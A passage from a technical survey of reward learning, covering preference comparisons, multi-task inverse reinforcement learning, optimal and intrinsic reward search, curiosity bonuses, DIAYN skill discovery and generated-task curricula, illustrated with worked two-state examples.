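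Comparisons give information that demonstrations lack, because they depend directly on the rewards in the clips and not on how well the person plans. Suppose one clip shows a single step in R with action 2, and another shows one in L with action 1. Under the true reward of the two-state world, a person would prefer the clip in R 73 per cent of the time. Under the shaped reward they would almost never prefer it, because it scores −9 and the clip in L scores 9. A few comparisons are therefore enough to rule out the shaped reward, which even unlimited demonstrations in the original world could not do.

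This works only if people judge clips solely by what happens in them. If they also favour clips that end in a promising position, they compare something closer to $r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, and the learned reward again includes the value function. Comparing clips of equal length also can't determine the reward's additive constant, because adding 1 to every reward raises both sums equally. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still applies in principle, since someone who always picked the worse clip would give the same answers as someone with the opposite preferences. But assuming that people can usually point to the clip they prefer is much more plausible than assuming that they plan almost optimally.

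A reward learned from people's comparisons is reliable only for behaviour similar to what they compared. When Christiano and co-authors collected all the comparisons before training instead of during it, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. People therefore have to keep comparing behaviour as the agent improves, and they have to do this for every task that has its own reward.

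## Learning rewards for many tasks from pooled demonstrations

If IRL starts from scratch on each task, learning earlier tasks doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations it needs for later ones. Finn and colleagues used 25 to 30 demonstrations for each of their robot's two tasks, so at that rate a thousand tasks would take at least 25,000, even if they were all similar. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that related tasks usually have similar reward functions, so a program should need fewer demonstrations for a new task if it uses what it learned from earlier ones.

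Recordings of people also tend to contain a mix of unlabeled tasks. For *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) watched people sort onions at a farm. The workers sometimes picked up an onion to inspect it and sometimes rolled the onions to see more of their surface, which was faster but less accurate. An IRL method that assumes a single reward can't explain both habits.

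In the two-state world, suppose half the recordings come from someone who wants to be in R and takes action 1 nine times in ten, and half from someone who wants to be in L and takes action 2 nine times in ten. Action 1 then makes up half of all moves, so the method infers no preference between the two states, even though both people have a strong one.

### A prior that the tasks share

Bayesian IRL starts with a prior over rewards. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf made this prior something to learn as well. Their hierarchical model has three levels:

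$$\phi\sim\eta,\qquad R_i\sim\phi,\qquad d_i\sim P(d_i\mid R_i).$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of task $i$ and $d_i$ is its recording, whose probability follows the same exponential rule as in Bayesian IRL, with a separate number $c_i$ for each demonstrator in place of $\alpha$. The distribution $\phi$ describes which rewards are common in this family of tasks, and $\eta$ is what the observer believes about $\phi$ beforehand. (The values of $c_i$ also come from a shared distribution, left out here for brevity.) Bayes' rule updates all the levels together:

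$$P(\phi,R_1,\dots,R_M\mid d_1,\dots,d_M)\;\propto\;\eta(\phi)\prod_{i=1}^M\phi(R_i)\,P(d_i\mid R_i).$$

Suppose the observer of the two-state world at first considers two populations equally likely. In one, 90 per cent of people want to be in R and the rest want to be in L. In the other, the shares are reversed. Ten people have clearly shown that they want R, so the first population is now almost certain. An eleventh person makes a single move, action 1. With $c=1$, the observer now puts the chance that this person wants R at 96 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for an observer who ignored the first ten people.

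The shared prior makes people with unusual goals harder to recognise. If the eleventh person wants L, they must take action 2 three times in a row before the observer considers L more likely than R.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the exponential rule hard to justify, so they also proposed a version with a prior on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best return. It resembles the feasible reward set, with a probability distribution in place of a declared maximum loss. For a finite list of candidate rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that sampling $K$ policies keeps the expected error in the estimated values below

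$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt K}\Big(2+\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln K}\Big).$$

At a discount of 0.9, about 1,100 samples bring this bound down to a tenth of the maximum return.

The larger difficulty is computation. The simplest algorithm for the first model draws a random reward for every task and weights the whole draw by how well it explains all the recordings. If a random reward has a one in ten chance of fitting a recording, a draw fits all of twenty recordings about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf suggest more efficient samplers, but Gleave and Habryka consider the problem intractable even for worlds of moderate size.

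### Sorting recordings without labels

The hierarchical model assumes that the observer knows which recordings belong to the same task. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, dropped this assumption and sorted the recordings with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for finding hidden groups:

1. Guess a reward $R_k$ and a share $\rho_k$ for each group.
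2. Compute the probability that recording $i$ belongs to group $k$, which is $w_{ik}=\rho_kP(d_i\mid R_k)\big/\sum_j\rho_jP(d_i\mid R_j)$.
3. Fit each group's reward again by IRL, counting every recording in proportion to $w_{ik}$. Update the shares and go back to step 2.

Suppose each recording in the mixed two-state data has ten moves, with action 1 used nine times in half the recordings and once in the other half. The first guess is that group A takes action 1 in 60 per cent of moves and group B in 40 per cent. A recording with nine uses of action 1 then belongs to group A with probability 0.96. Refitting raises group A's rate to 87 per cent, and the next round raises it to 90. The inferred differences between the rewards of R and L are then 2.44 and −2.44 for the two groups, whereas the single-reward method gave zero. However, if both groups start at 50 per cent, every recording fits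 both equally well and the guesses never change.

A poor starting point can spoil the result, so *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) first clusters the demonstrations by their features. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) addresses the case where the number of groups is unknown. It uses a Dirichlet process, a prior under which each demonstration either joins an existing group, with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one.

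Arora and colleagues combined this kind of clustering with maximum entropy IRL and a preference for few groups. They tested it on a simulation of the two onion-sorting habits, with a robot arm in place of the worker. The table shows how many of the 12 blemished and 12 good onions ended up in the reject bin.

| Behaviour | Careful inspection: blemished, good | Rolling: blemished, good |
|---|---|---|
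| Demonstrator | 4, 0 | 8, 4 |
| Maximum entropy with clustering | 3, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Choi and Kim's method | 2, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method | 3, 1 | 5, 4 |

The new method came closest to the demonstrator, but only by one or two onions. It also found the correct number of groups in most runs. With the careful behaviour it had learned, the robot sometimes kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

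Clustering saves people the work of labelling demonstrations, but it doesn't reduce the number needed. Gleave and Habryka note that once the demonstrations are sorted, each group becomes a separate single-task problem, and nothing learned about one group helps with another.

### Pulling rewards towards their average

Gleave and Habryka's own method keeps the labels and shares information between tasks through one extra term. For each task $i$, it looks for the weights $\theta_i$ that maximise

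$$\sum_j\log P(\tau_{ij}\mid\theta_i)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta_i-\bar\theta\|^2,$$

where $\tau_{ij}$ is the task's $j$-th demonstration and $\bar\theta$ is the current average of the weights over all tasks. The first term is the usual fit of maximum causal entropy IRL. The second pulls each task's weights towards the average.

The two-state world shows the effect of $\lambda$. Each task there has a single weight, the difference $r_R-r_L$. If the average weight is 2.44 and a new demonstrator makes one move, action 2, the best fit without the penalty is an infinitely strong preference for L. With $\lambda=0.1$ the estimate is −0.7, a mild preference for L. With $\lambda=1$ it is 1.7, still a preference for R.

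The main experiment used a 9-by-9 grid with walls, lava, gold and silver. One task rewarded silver, another gold, and the third both. All three penalised lava equally. The program received 1,000 trajectories for each of two tasks and between 0 and 100 for the remaining one. It had no list of features, so it had to learn a separate reward for every square.

With two trajectories of the remaining task, the method found a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and in its best run it needed only one. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 in its best run, and several of its runs still earned negative returns after 100. Fitting one reward to all the data worked for the task that rewarded both metals but never earned a positive return on the other two. Every method failed on the gold or silver task when given no trajectories of it, so the one or two demonstrations supplied information the pool lacked.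 Gleave and Habryka tried $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and 0.1 worked best, though the choice hardly mattered after 20 trajectories.

The method needs known dynamics and a small environment. For larger problems, Gleave and Habryka turned to adversarial IRL. Similar parameters in a neural network don't guarantee similar rewards, so they used meta-learning to find starting parameters from which a few training steps would produce the reward for any task in the family.

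Gleave and Habryka tested this on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each side. One flag was worth 100 points and the other −100. When the 100-point flag was always on the same side, meta-learning worked, but so did single-task IRL. When the side changed at random between episodes, adversarial IRL couldn't reliably learn even one task from 100 trajectories, so the meta-learner had no working method to build on. They suspect that adversarial training works poorly when good behaviour takes two distinct forms.

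### A reward from one demonstration

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEMIRL, a method that handles both unlabelled demonstrations and neural-network rewards. PEMIRL trains three networks. An inference network $q(z\mid\tau)$ estimates a hidden task variable $z$ from a demonstration. A reward network $f(s,a,z)$ and a policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ take $z$ as an extra input and otherwise train as in adversarial IRL.

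Nothing in adversarial training forces the reward network to use $z$. It could ignore the variable and learn one reward for everyone, which is how the mixed recordings in the two-state world led to no preference at all. Yu and colleagues prevent this with mutual information, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about the task:

$$I(z;\tau)=\mathbb E\big[\log p(z\mid\tau)-\log p(z)\big].$$

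For two equally common tasks, this is zero if the agent behaves the same way in both and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ if every trajectory identifies the task. In the two-state world, with people who make a mistake one time in ten, a single move provides 0.37 and ten moves provide nearly all of the 0.69.

Since nobody can compute $p(z\mid\tau)$ exactly, the inference network stands in for it. Training then minimises

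$$\mathbb E_z\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(\tau\mid z)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau\mid z)\big)\Big]-\mathbb E_{z,\;\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[\log q(z\mid\tau)\big].$$

The first term measures how much the demonstrators' trajectories, $p_E$, differ from those the learned reward would produce, $p_\theta$. The second favours rewards whose trajectories let the inference network recover $z$. In each round, the program infers $z$ for a batch of demonstrations, runs the policy with those values and updates the three networks.

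After training, the user gives one demonstration of a new task. The inference network estimates $z$ from it, and $f$ with that $z$ is the new reward. Videos on Yu and colleagues' project page show the advantage over copying behaviour directly. In a maze, they demonstrated a new goal once and then moved the wall. A policy trained on the inferred reward reached the goal, while the best rival method, which imitates behaviour directly, got stuck at the wall. A four-legged robot with two disabled legs also learned to walk in the demonstrated direction.

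The method needs the whole training pool as well as the single demonstration, and the agent still has to practise in the changed environment. The new task must also come from the same family as the old ones, and the derivation assumes that all tasks have the same deterministic dynamics. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines tasks more broadly, allowing them to differ in their dynamics and starting states as well as their rewards.

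Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied PEMIRL's design to chemical plants, whose control records often mix several operating conditions. One test used 2,112 shuffled recordings from a simulated bioreactor with two settings. The trained controller reproduced a different pattern of control for each setting and scored slightly below the demonstrators. But the reward formula was the same in both settings, and only the reactor's response differed. The test therefore shows that the method can tell two plants apart, which is easier than inferring two different goals. (In a second case, the target temperature varies.)

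### Finding the task that an old attempt suits

Eysenbach and colleagues apply IRL to the learner's own past attempts, which need no demonstrator. If a robot tries to lift a block and pushes it into a drawer, the attempt is a poor example of lifting but a good example of putting the block away. Their method infers which task each old trajectory would have suited, changes its label accordingly and trains on the result. Assuming that a trajectory came from a soft-optimal agent, the probability of task $z$ is

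$$q(z\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p(z)\exp\Big(\sum_t r_z(s_t,a_t)-\log Z_z\Big).$$

The normalising term $Z_z$ is the one from maximum entropy IRL, computed for the reward of task $z$. It measures how easy it is to earn reward in that task.

An earlier technique for goal-reaching tasks labels each trajectory with the state it ended in. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this is a special case of their formula, in which the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere but the goal. The formula also works for tasks other than reaching a state.

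The normalising term matters when some tasks give higher rewards than others. For example, suppose an agent in the two-state world starts in L and makes two moves, without discounting. The first task gives a reward of 1 for each arrival in R. The second gives 3 for each arrival in L and 2 for each arrival in R. A trajectory that goes to R and stays there gets a total reward of 2 in the first task and 4 in the second. If the program chose the task with the higher total reward, it would assign every trajectory to the second task.

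The values of $\log Z_z$ are 2.63 for the first task and 6.63 for the second. Subtracting them from the trajectory's total reward under each task gives log-probabilities of −0.63 and −2.63, so the trajectory belongs to the first task with probability 0.88. Without the normalising term, that probability would be 0.12.

Eysenbach and colleagues confirmed this on a simulated running robot by adding a constant to one task's reward. Performance got worse as the constant grew when they left out the normalising term, but stayed the same when they included it. Scaling a task's reward can still bias the method, although they claim it cannot. Suppose one task gives a reward of 1 for each arrival in R and the other gives 10 for each arrival in L. A trajectory that visits each state once is then assigned to the first task almost every time, because a task with large rewards is assigned only near-perfect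 trajectories. If both rewards were 1, the trajectory would be equally likely to be assigned to either task.

In practice, the program compares each piece of experience with the tasks in the current batch and estimates $Z_z$ from the same batch. It can then train a policy on the relabelled data by reinforcement learning or behavioural cloning. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that exact relabelling never moves the data further from the ideal distribution of tasks and trajectories. The guaranteed improvement is large when the old labels were nearly random and disappears once the policy is optimal.

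On six simulated goal-reaching problems, the method always learned at least as fast as the other ways of relabelling. In two versions with very rare rewards, it was the only one that learned. Random relabelling was competitive elsewhere. On three broader families of tasks, the method learned faster than random relabelling or no relabelling, and in two of them it also reached clearly higher final rewards.

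Relabelling also helped cloning. The researchers removed the task labels from several sets of demonstrations, including 900 demonstrations of nine tasks at a desk. Cloning the unlabelled data did no better than acting at random, but cloning after relabelling earned much more reward.

The method needs the reward functions $r_z$ from the start. It works out which known task a trajectory suits, so it can't discover a task that nobody has specified. Eysenbach and colleagues recommend a broad family of rewards, since the agent will never learn a task that the family leaves out.

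### Rewards for how to behave

Tasks in the same household may have little in common as goals but still share rules of conduct. A robot that mops floors and takes out the rubbish should handle fragile things gently in both jobs, save electricity and close the cupboard doors. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, therefore split the reward of task $i$ into two parts:

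$$r_i(s,a,s')=\bar r_i(s,a,s')+r_{\text{cs}}(s,a,s').$$

The designer writes the task reward $\bar r_i$, which only has to specify the goal. Adversarial IRL learns the "common-sense" reward $r_{\text{cs}}$, using a separate policy for each task and one network for $r_{\text{cs}}$ that all tasks share.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm and two simple rules, one to keep the gripper near a set speed and the other to keep the size of the arm's commands near a set value. Glazer and colleagues first learned a reward for each rule from 60,000 demonstrations of a single task. The policy trained alongside the reward followed the rule. But when they froze the reward and used it to train a new agent on the same task, that agent did not follow the rule. For the speed rule, the correlation between the learned and true rewards was only 0.18.

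The pouring reward in Finn and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness, as did Gleave and Habryka's adversarial rewards, which failed to train new policies from most random starts. A reward trained together with a policy only has to correct that policy's current mistakes. A new policy starts with different mistakes, and the final reward may never have been trained on them.

Training on five target positions within one task helped with new positions, where new agents reached 82 to 93 per cent of the set speed or command size. On other tasks they reached only 20 to 63 per cent, about what an agent reaches without a common-sense reward. Training on six different tasks, with five targets each, produced rewards that worked on a task outside the training set.

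| Reward for the new agent | Speed (target 0.8) | Task success | Command size (target 3) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Task reward and learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
| Whole reward learned by multi-task IRL | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

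The correlation with the true reward on the new task was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for command size. These results seem to be due to the variety of tasks, because a pattern specific to one task can't explain the demonstrations of all the others. Giving the program the task rewards also helped. The method in the last row had to learn everything from demonstrations, and it did worse even though it also received demonstrations of the test task.

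Both rules only keep one number near a target, which requires much less than knowing how to treat fragile things. The demonstrators were programs trained on the exact sum of the two rewards, and the pool held 10,000 demonstrations per task. Varying the tasks also doesn't remove the shaping ambiguity if the dynamics never change.

### What people still supply

Pooling requires most of the demonstrations at the start. In Gleave and Habryka's grid, the last task needed only two trajectories, but the other two had already used 2,000. Collecting that many is worthwhile if hundreds of similar tasks follow, but not if only the first three are needed.

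Someone also has to decide what belongs in the pool. Depending on the method, people supply labels, a family of candidate rewards or a correct task reward for each job. PEMIRL requires the least human input because it needs only unlabelled demonstrations, but a person still has to demonstrate each new task once, and the task has to resemble those in the pool.

A program may give no warning when this resemblance is missing. Suppose the pool in the two-state world contains only "be in R" and "be in L", and a new person wants to alternate between the states. Their recording contains equal numbers of both actions, so it fits the two known tasks equally well. If the program has to choose one of them, the agent will settle in a single state. More recordings of the same person won't help, because the right reward is not among the candidates.

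## Generating objectives without demonstrations, 2009–2022

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a demonstrator who can already do the task. Animals can learn without one because they are born liking food and disliking pain. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treated evolution as a search over reward functions and ran a similar search on a computer.

They separate two things that earlier sections treated as one. The agent learns from a reward function $r$, as usual. A fitness function $F$ then scores the agent's whole life, including the clumsy early part, and the agent never sees this score. The optimal reward is the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average:

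$$r^* = \arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\; \mathbb E_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards to search, $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$, and $h$ is the history that results when agent $A$ learns from reward $r$ in that environment. The fitness function is itself one of the candidate rewards, so the optimal reward can't do worse than it.

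A reward that differs from the fitness measure can do better than the fitness measure itself if the learner is limited. Suppose an agent in the two-state world starts in L and plans only one step ahead, and its fitness is its return for "be in R". If its reward is also "be in R", the immediate reward depends only on where the agent already is, so it chooses between the two actions at random and its fitness averages 4.5. If it instead gets a reward of 1 for taking action 1, it goes straight to R and its fitness is 9. This is the button-pressing reward that failed when someone swapped the two actions. If the actions were swapped in half of the agent's environments, its average fitness would fall back to 4.5, so the best reward depends on both the agent and its environments.

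### Water, boxes and play

Singh and colleagues' first experiment used the food-and-water world that Booth and colleagues later gave to their participants. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry, so water did not directly add to it. The locations of the food and water varied between environments, always in different corners, but stayed fixed during each lifetime of 75,000 steps. They tested 3,240 reward functions and ran a Q-learning agent with each one.

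The best reward found gives −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it is only hungry, and at least 0.5 when it isn't hungry. It therefore penalises thirst, as does every other reward that beat the best one based on fitness alone. Fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04. Some rewards kept the agent from getting thirsty but made drinking so attractive that it rarely ate.

An agent with unlimited time wouldn't need the thirst penalty, since it would eventually learn through Q-learning that drinking makes eating possible. The penalty saves each agent from discovering this itself. The agent still has to learn where the water is, because that differs between environments.

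The second experiment had two boxes with food inside. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step, before it escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a smaller penalty for hunger while a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). With this reward, the agent spent the first 10,000 steps opening boxes, so it had already learned to open them when food appeared. An agent with a fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

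Psychologists would call the box-opening intrinsically motivated, because the agent does it for no outside benefit. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of this work by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, argues that intrinsic and ordinary motivation differ only in degree. Eating, like play, only predicts reproductive success, though it does so more directly.

### Rewards that make up for a weakness

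Besides a short life, an agent can be limited by a bad model of the world. In a third experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, and when the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The agent couldn't see the worm from a distance. It planned perfectly, but its model treated the current observation as the full state, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before.

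| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 for eating | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 60.5 |
| Best found: eating, plus a bonus for actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

The agent with the "correct" reward did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward weighted the bonus at 0.989 and eating at 0.147, and the bonus was enough to make the agent leave the corridor where it wrongly expected food.

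Potential shaping couldn't have fixed this. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in any Markov decision process, including the agent's mistaken model of its environment. An agent that solves its model exactly will therefore get stuck in the same place with or without shaping. Shaping would have worked for the one-step planner, however, because a good potential adds information about distant rewards to the immediate reward.

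Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, centred the theory on the agent's limits. The designer has a reward function that expresses what the designer wants, but may give the agent a different one. This can help only if the agent is limited. Sorg tested this with the same corridors, but now the agent could see the worm and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. Without planning, the agent acted randomly whatever its reward. When it planned eight or more steps ahead, the designer's own reward produced the best behaviour. Between these extremes, a well-chosen alternative reward improved behaviour, sometimes as much as planning two steps further.

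A limited agent may need goals that contradict its designer's. In another of Sorg's worlds, worms are easy to get and worth 0.04. Fish are worth 1, but to catch one the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward for lives of different lengths.

| Length of life | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
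|---|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 steps | slightly positive | zero |
| 12,000 to 25,000 steps | strongly positive | strongly negative |
| 26,000 steps or more | strongly negative | strongly positive |

In the middle row, the agent does best with a negative reward for fish, the food its designer values most. It has time to learn to fish but too little time afterwards to benefit, so the negative reward steers it away from fishing. When Sorg made the agent explore more at random, the switch to fish came later. Booth and colleagues found the same dependence when changing a setting of the learning algorithm changed their ranking of rewards.

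A reward designed around an agent's weakness can also work in more than one world. One of Sorg's agents looked for food that appeared in one of two corners, and one route between them led through a dark room where two squares looked the same to its sensor. With the designer's reward, the agent kept entering the room and coming out on the same side. A penalty for visiting places where its predictions had failed, along with a small bonus for trying new things, made it take another route and raised its food per step from 0.014 to 0.090. The same reward, unchanged, gave 0.078 in a world with a strong wind that the agent also modelled badly, compared with 0.034 for the designer's reward and 0.081 for a reward tuned for the wind. Both worlds are tiny, but neither the penalty nor the bonus uses anything specific to either.

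### Who writes the fitness function?

Searching for rewards takes a lot of computation because it judges each candidate by an entire lifetime of learning. Testing 54,000 rewards in 200 environments each takes 10.8 million lifetimes, even with the settings of the learning algorithm fixed. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which keeps the reward-computing programs that score well and varies them to produce new ones. In the world with food and water, the evolved rewards beat the best one from the exhaustive search. Adding two or four random numbers as inputs slowed the search only a little.

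Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) write in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* that such a search should help most when there are many different environments, when environments change, and when lives are short. W. Langdon, who catalogued the paper for a bibliography of genetic programming, judged the improvement slight when the environment stayed fixed and larger when it changed or lives were short. Sorg's account would predict this, since a long life in a fixed environment gives the learner time to overcome a poor reward.

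All these searches need a fitness function, and in each experiment the researchers wrote it. Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences. That assumption was harmless when the goal was to eat worms, but it leaves out the difficulty that led people to IRL. A search of this kind can find a reward from which a car learns to drive quickly, but the designers still have to decide how bad a crash is and include that in the fitness function. If they get it wrong, a better search will produce a car that is better optimized for the wrong objective.

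Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, came closest to doing without a written fitness function. Their simulated animals inherit a reward function with small mutations, use energy as they move, and die of hunger or old age. Those that eat well have more offspring. From random starting values, the animals reliably evolved a positive reward for food. Their rewards for movement fell into two groups, one slightly negative and the other strongly positive, even though animals rewarded for moving waste energy. The evolved rewards serve survival in the simulated world, not a human purpose.

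### Curiosity

Researchers had also been writing rewards based on what the agent knows rather than on an outside task. The simplest is a novelty bonus, such as one proportional to $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The bonus fades as the agent gains experience, which makes it useful for exploring on the way to some other goal. In the two-state world, it would lead the agent to try all four state-action pairs, after which there would be little left to explore.

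Counting fails in large worlds, where an agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice. A common substitute is to reward prediction error, so that the agent predicts the next state and gets more reward the further off it was. A well-known weakness is that the agent may keep watching something random, such as a fair coin being tossed. Its best prediction is heads with probability one half, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, so the reward never falls. Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposals from the 1990s, which Sorg includes in a survey of such rewards, avoid this by rewarding a reduction in the error, so the agent gets no reward from the coin once it has learned the odds.

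Curiosity gives an agent a reason to explore, but it supplies a single reward that changes over time. To learn many tasks, an agent needs many fixed rewards.

### Skills that a program can tell apart

*Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), by Eysenbach, Gupta, Ibarz and Levine, describes a method, DIAYN, that produces a whole family of rewards. The program draws a skill label $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$ and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator $q(z\mid s)$, sees only the current state and guesses the label. The policy's reward is

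$$r_z(s)=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z),$$

so a skill earns more when it visits states that give its label away. (DIAYN also adds a bonus for random actions.)

The formula comes from mutual information, the same quantity that PEMIRL uses to tie demonstrations to tasks. Between skills and states it is

$$I(z;s)=\mathbb E\big[\log p(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big].$$

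The inequality holds because no estimate of the label's probabilities can score better on average than the true probabilities. Improving the discriminator narrows the gap between the two sides, and improving the policy raises the right-hand side.

Suppose there are two equally likely skills in the two-state world, and by chance skill A spends 60 per cent of its time in L and skill B spends 40 per cent. The best discriminator assigns A a probability of 0.6 in L and 0.4 in R. Skill A therefore earns $\ln 0.6-\ln 0.5=0.18$ in L and $\ln 0.4-\ln 0.5=-0.22$ in R, so it learns to spend more time in L, while B learns to go to R. As the skills separate, the discriminator's predictions become more accurate and the rewards grow, until one skill stays in L, the other stays in R, and each earns $\ln 1-\ln 0.5=0.69$ per step. The skills now perform the tasks "be in L" and "be in R", which nobody specified.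 The process doesn't indicate which task a person would want, and if B had happened to start with more time in L, the labels would have been swapped.

The discriminator also limits what can count as a skill. Suppose a third skill alternates between the states. It visits both equally often, so no single state identifies it. Its reward is zero, while the skills that stay in one state earn 0.69. Versions of the method whose discriminator takes whole trajectories as input could recognise it.

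On simulated robots, DIAYN found skills such as running forwards, running backwards and doing flips, all without a task reward.

### Practising on generated tasks

Gupta and colleagues, who had complained that meta-reinforcement learning moves the human work into choosing tasks, used DIAYN to choose them. Their program runs DIAYN, discards the policies and keeps the discriminator. It then draws labels $z$, each of which defines a training task with reward $\log q(z\mid s)$. (Leaving out $\log p(z)$ does not change the best policy when the labels are equally likely and every episode has the same length.) MAML, a standard meta-learning algorithm, trains on these tasks, and the user provides a real reward only at the end.

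Why should tasks that a machine made up prepare an agent for tasks that a person cares about? Gupta and colleagues answer with a worst-case argument. Consider tasks of the form "end the episode in state $g$", where the agent gets a reward only if it succeeds. The learner explores with a fixed policy until it happens to reach the goal, and from then on always returns there. If the exploring policy ends in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s)$, it needs $1/\rho(s)$ attempts on average to find a goal at $s$. Averaged over goals that come up with probability $p(s)$, the number of attempts is

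$$\sum_s \frac{p(s)}{\rho(s)},$$

which is smallest when $\rho(s)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(s)}$.

Suppose nine goals in ten are in R. The square-root rule sends the explorer to R three times in four, so the explorer needs $0.9/0.75+0.1/0.25=1.6$ attempts on average. If the designer doesn't know how the goals are split between the two states, the worst case is that they all lie in the state the explorer visits least. An explorer following the square-root rule would then need four attempts on average. An explorer that visits both states equally often needs two on average, wherever the goals are, and no other explorer has a better worst case.

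Maximizing the mutual information between a label and the final state produces uniform goals, because this information is largest when each label leads to exactly one final state and all final states are equally common. Meta-learning on these tasks therefore yields the learner with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the reward a learner loses by not knowing the tasks in advance.

The proof relies on the strong assumptions that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the learner doesn't remember where it has already failed. With memory, an explorer in the two-state world would need 1.5 attempts on average instead of 2. Gupta and colleagues also go beyond goals to tasks that reward only one exact trajectory, and show that the best explorer tries all trajectories equally often. With two actions and 30 moves, this takes about a billion attempts on average, which is the best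 possible worst case but far too many for the agent to be useful. The practical method also uses a discriminator of single states, which the proof for trajectories doesn't cover.

The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. They used a point moving on a plane, a two-legged runner that had to reach different speeds, and a four-legged robot that had to reach different positions. On all three, an agent trained on DIAYN's tasks learned new tasks faster than one that started from scratch. It also beat agents that had first explored for novelty, and agents that started from the best DIAYN skill and adjusted it.

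For the moving point and the runner, meta-learning on hand-made tasks was faster at first, but the generated tasks caught up, after about 100 steps for the point. For the four-legged robot, the hand-made tasks stayed ahead. When the hand-made tasks didn't match the test, they often did worse than the generated ones. Speed and position are probably favourable tests for this method, since they are obvious ways to tell one moving body from another.

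Even a discriminator with random weights produced tasks that helped in the point and four-legged robot environments. Much of the benefit seems to come from practising on any varied set of rewards in the real task's environment, because the dynamics stay the same.

DIAYN's tasks are fixed before meta-learning starts, so they can't respond to what the agent has since learned. *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jabri, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) changes the tasks during meta-learning. The method clusters the agent's recent trajectories, turns the clusters into tasks, meta-learns on them and then clusters the new trajectories. It works from camera images, where a naive discriminator could separate skills by trivial differences between pixels. In simulated navigation and object handling, the resulting agents transferred to tasks with hand-written rewards, and further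 meta-learning on a chosen set of tasks became more efficient.

### Goals and terrains of the right difficulty

A generator can also choose tasks by how hard they currently are for the agent. If an agent succeeds at a goal once in a hundred tries, ten attempts contain both a success and a failure only about one time in ten, so the agent usually has nothing to learn from. If it succeeds half the time, ten attempts almost always contain both.

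Florensa, Held, Geng and Abbeel used this idea in Goal GAN (2018). The method tests goals and identifies those the agent reaches in 10 to 90 per cent of attempts. A generative adversarial network, the kind of model behind GAIL, learns to produce more goals like these, and the agent practises on them. As the agent improves, goals near its starting point become too easy and the network produces more distant ones. A simulated four-legged robot learned to navigate a maze this way.

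However, the set of possible goals is fixed in advance. In the two-state world, the agent would soon reach both L and R every time, and the generator would have no goals left to propose.

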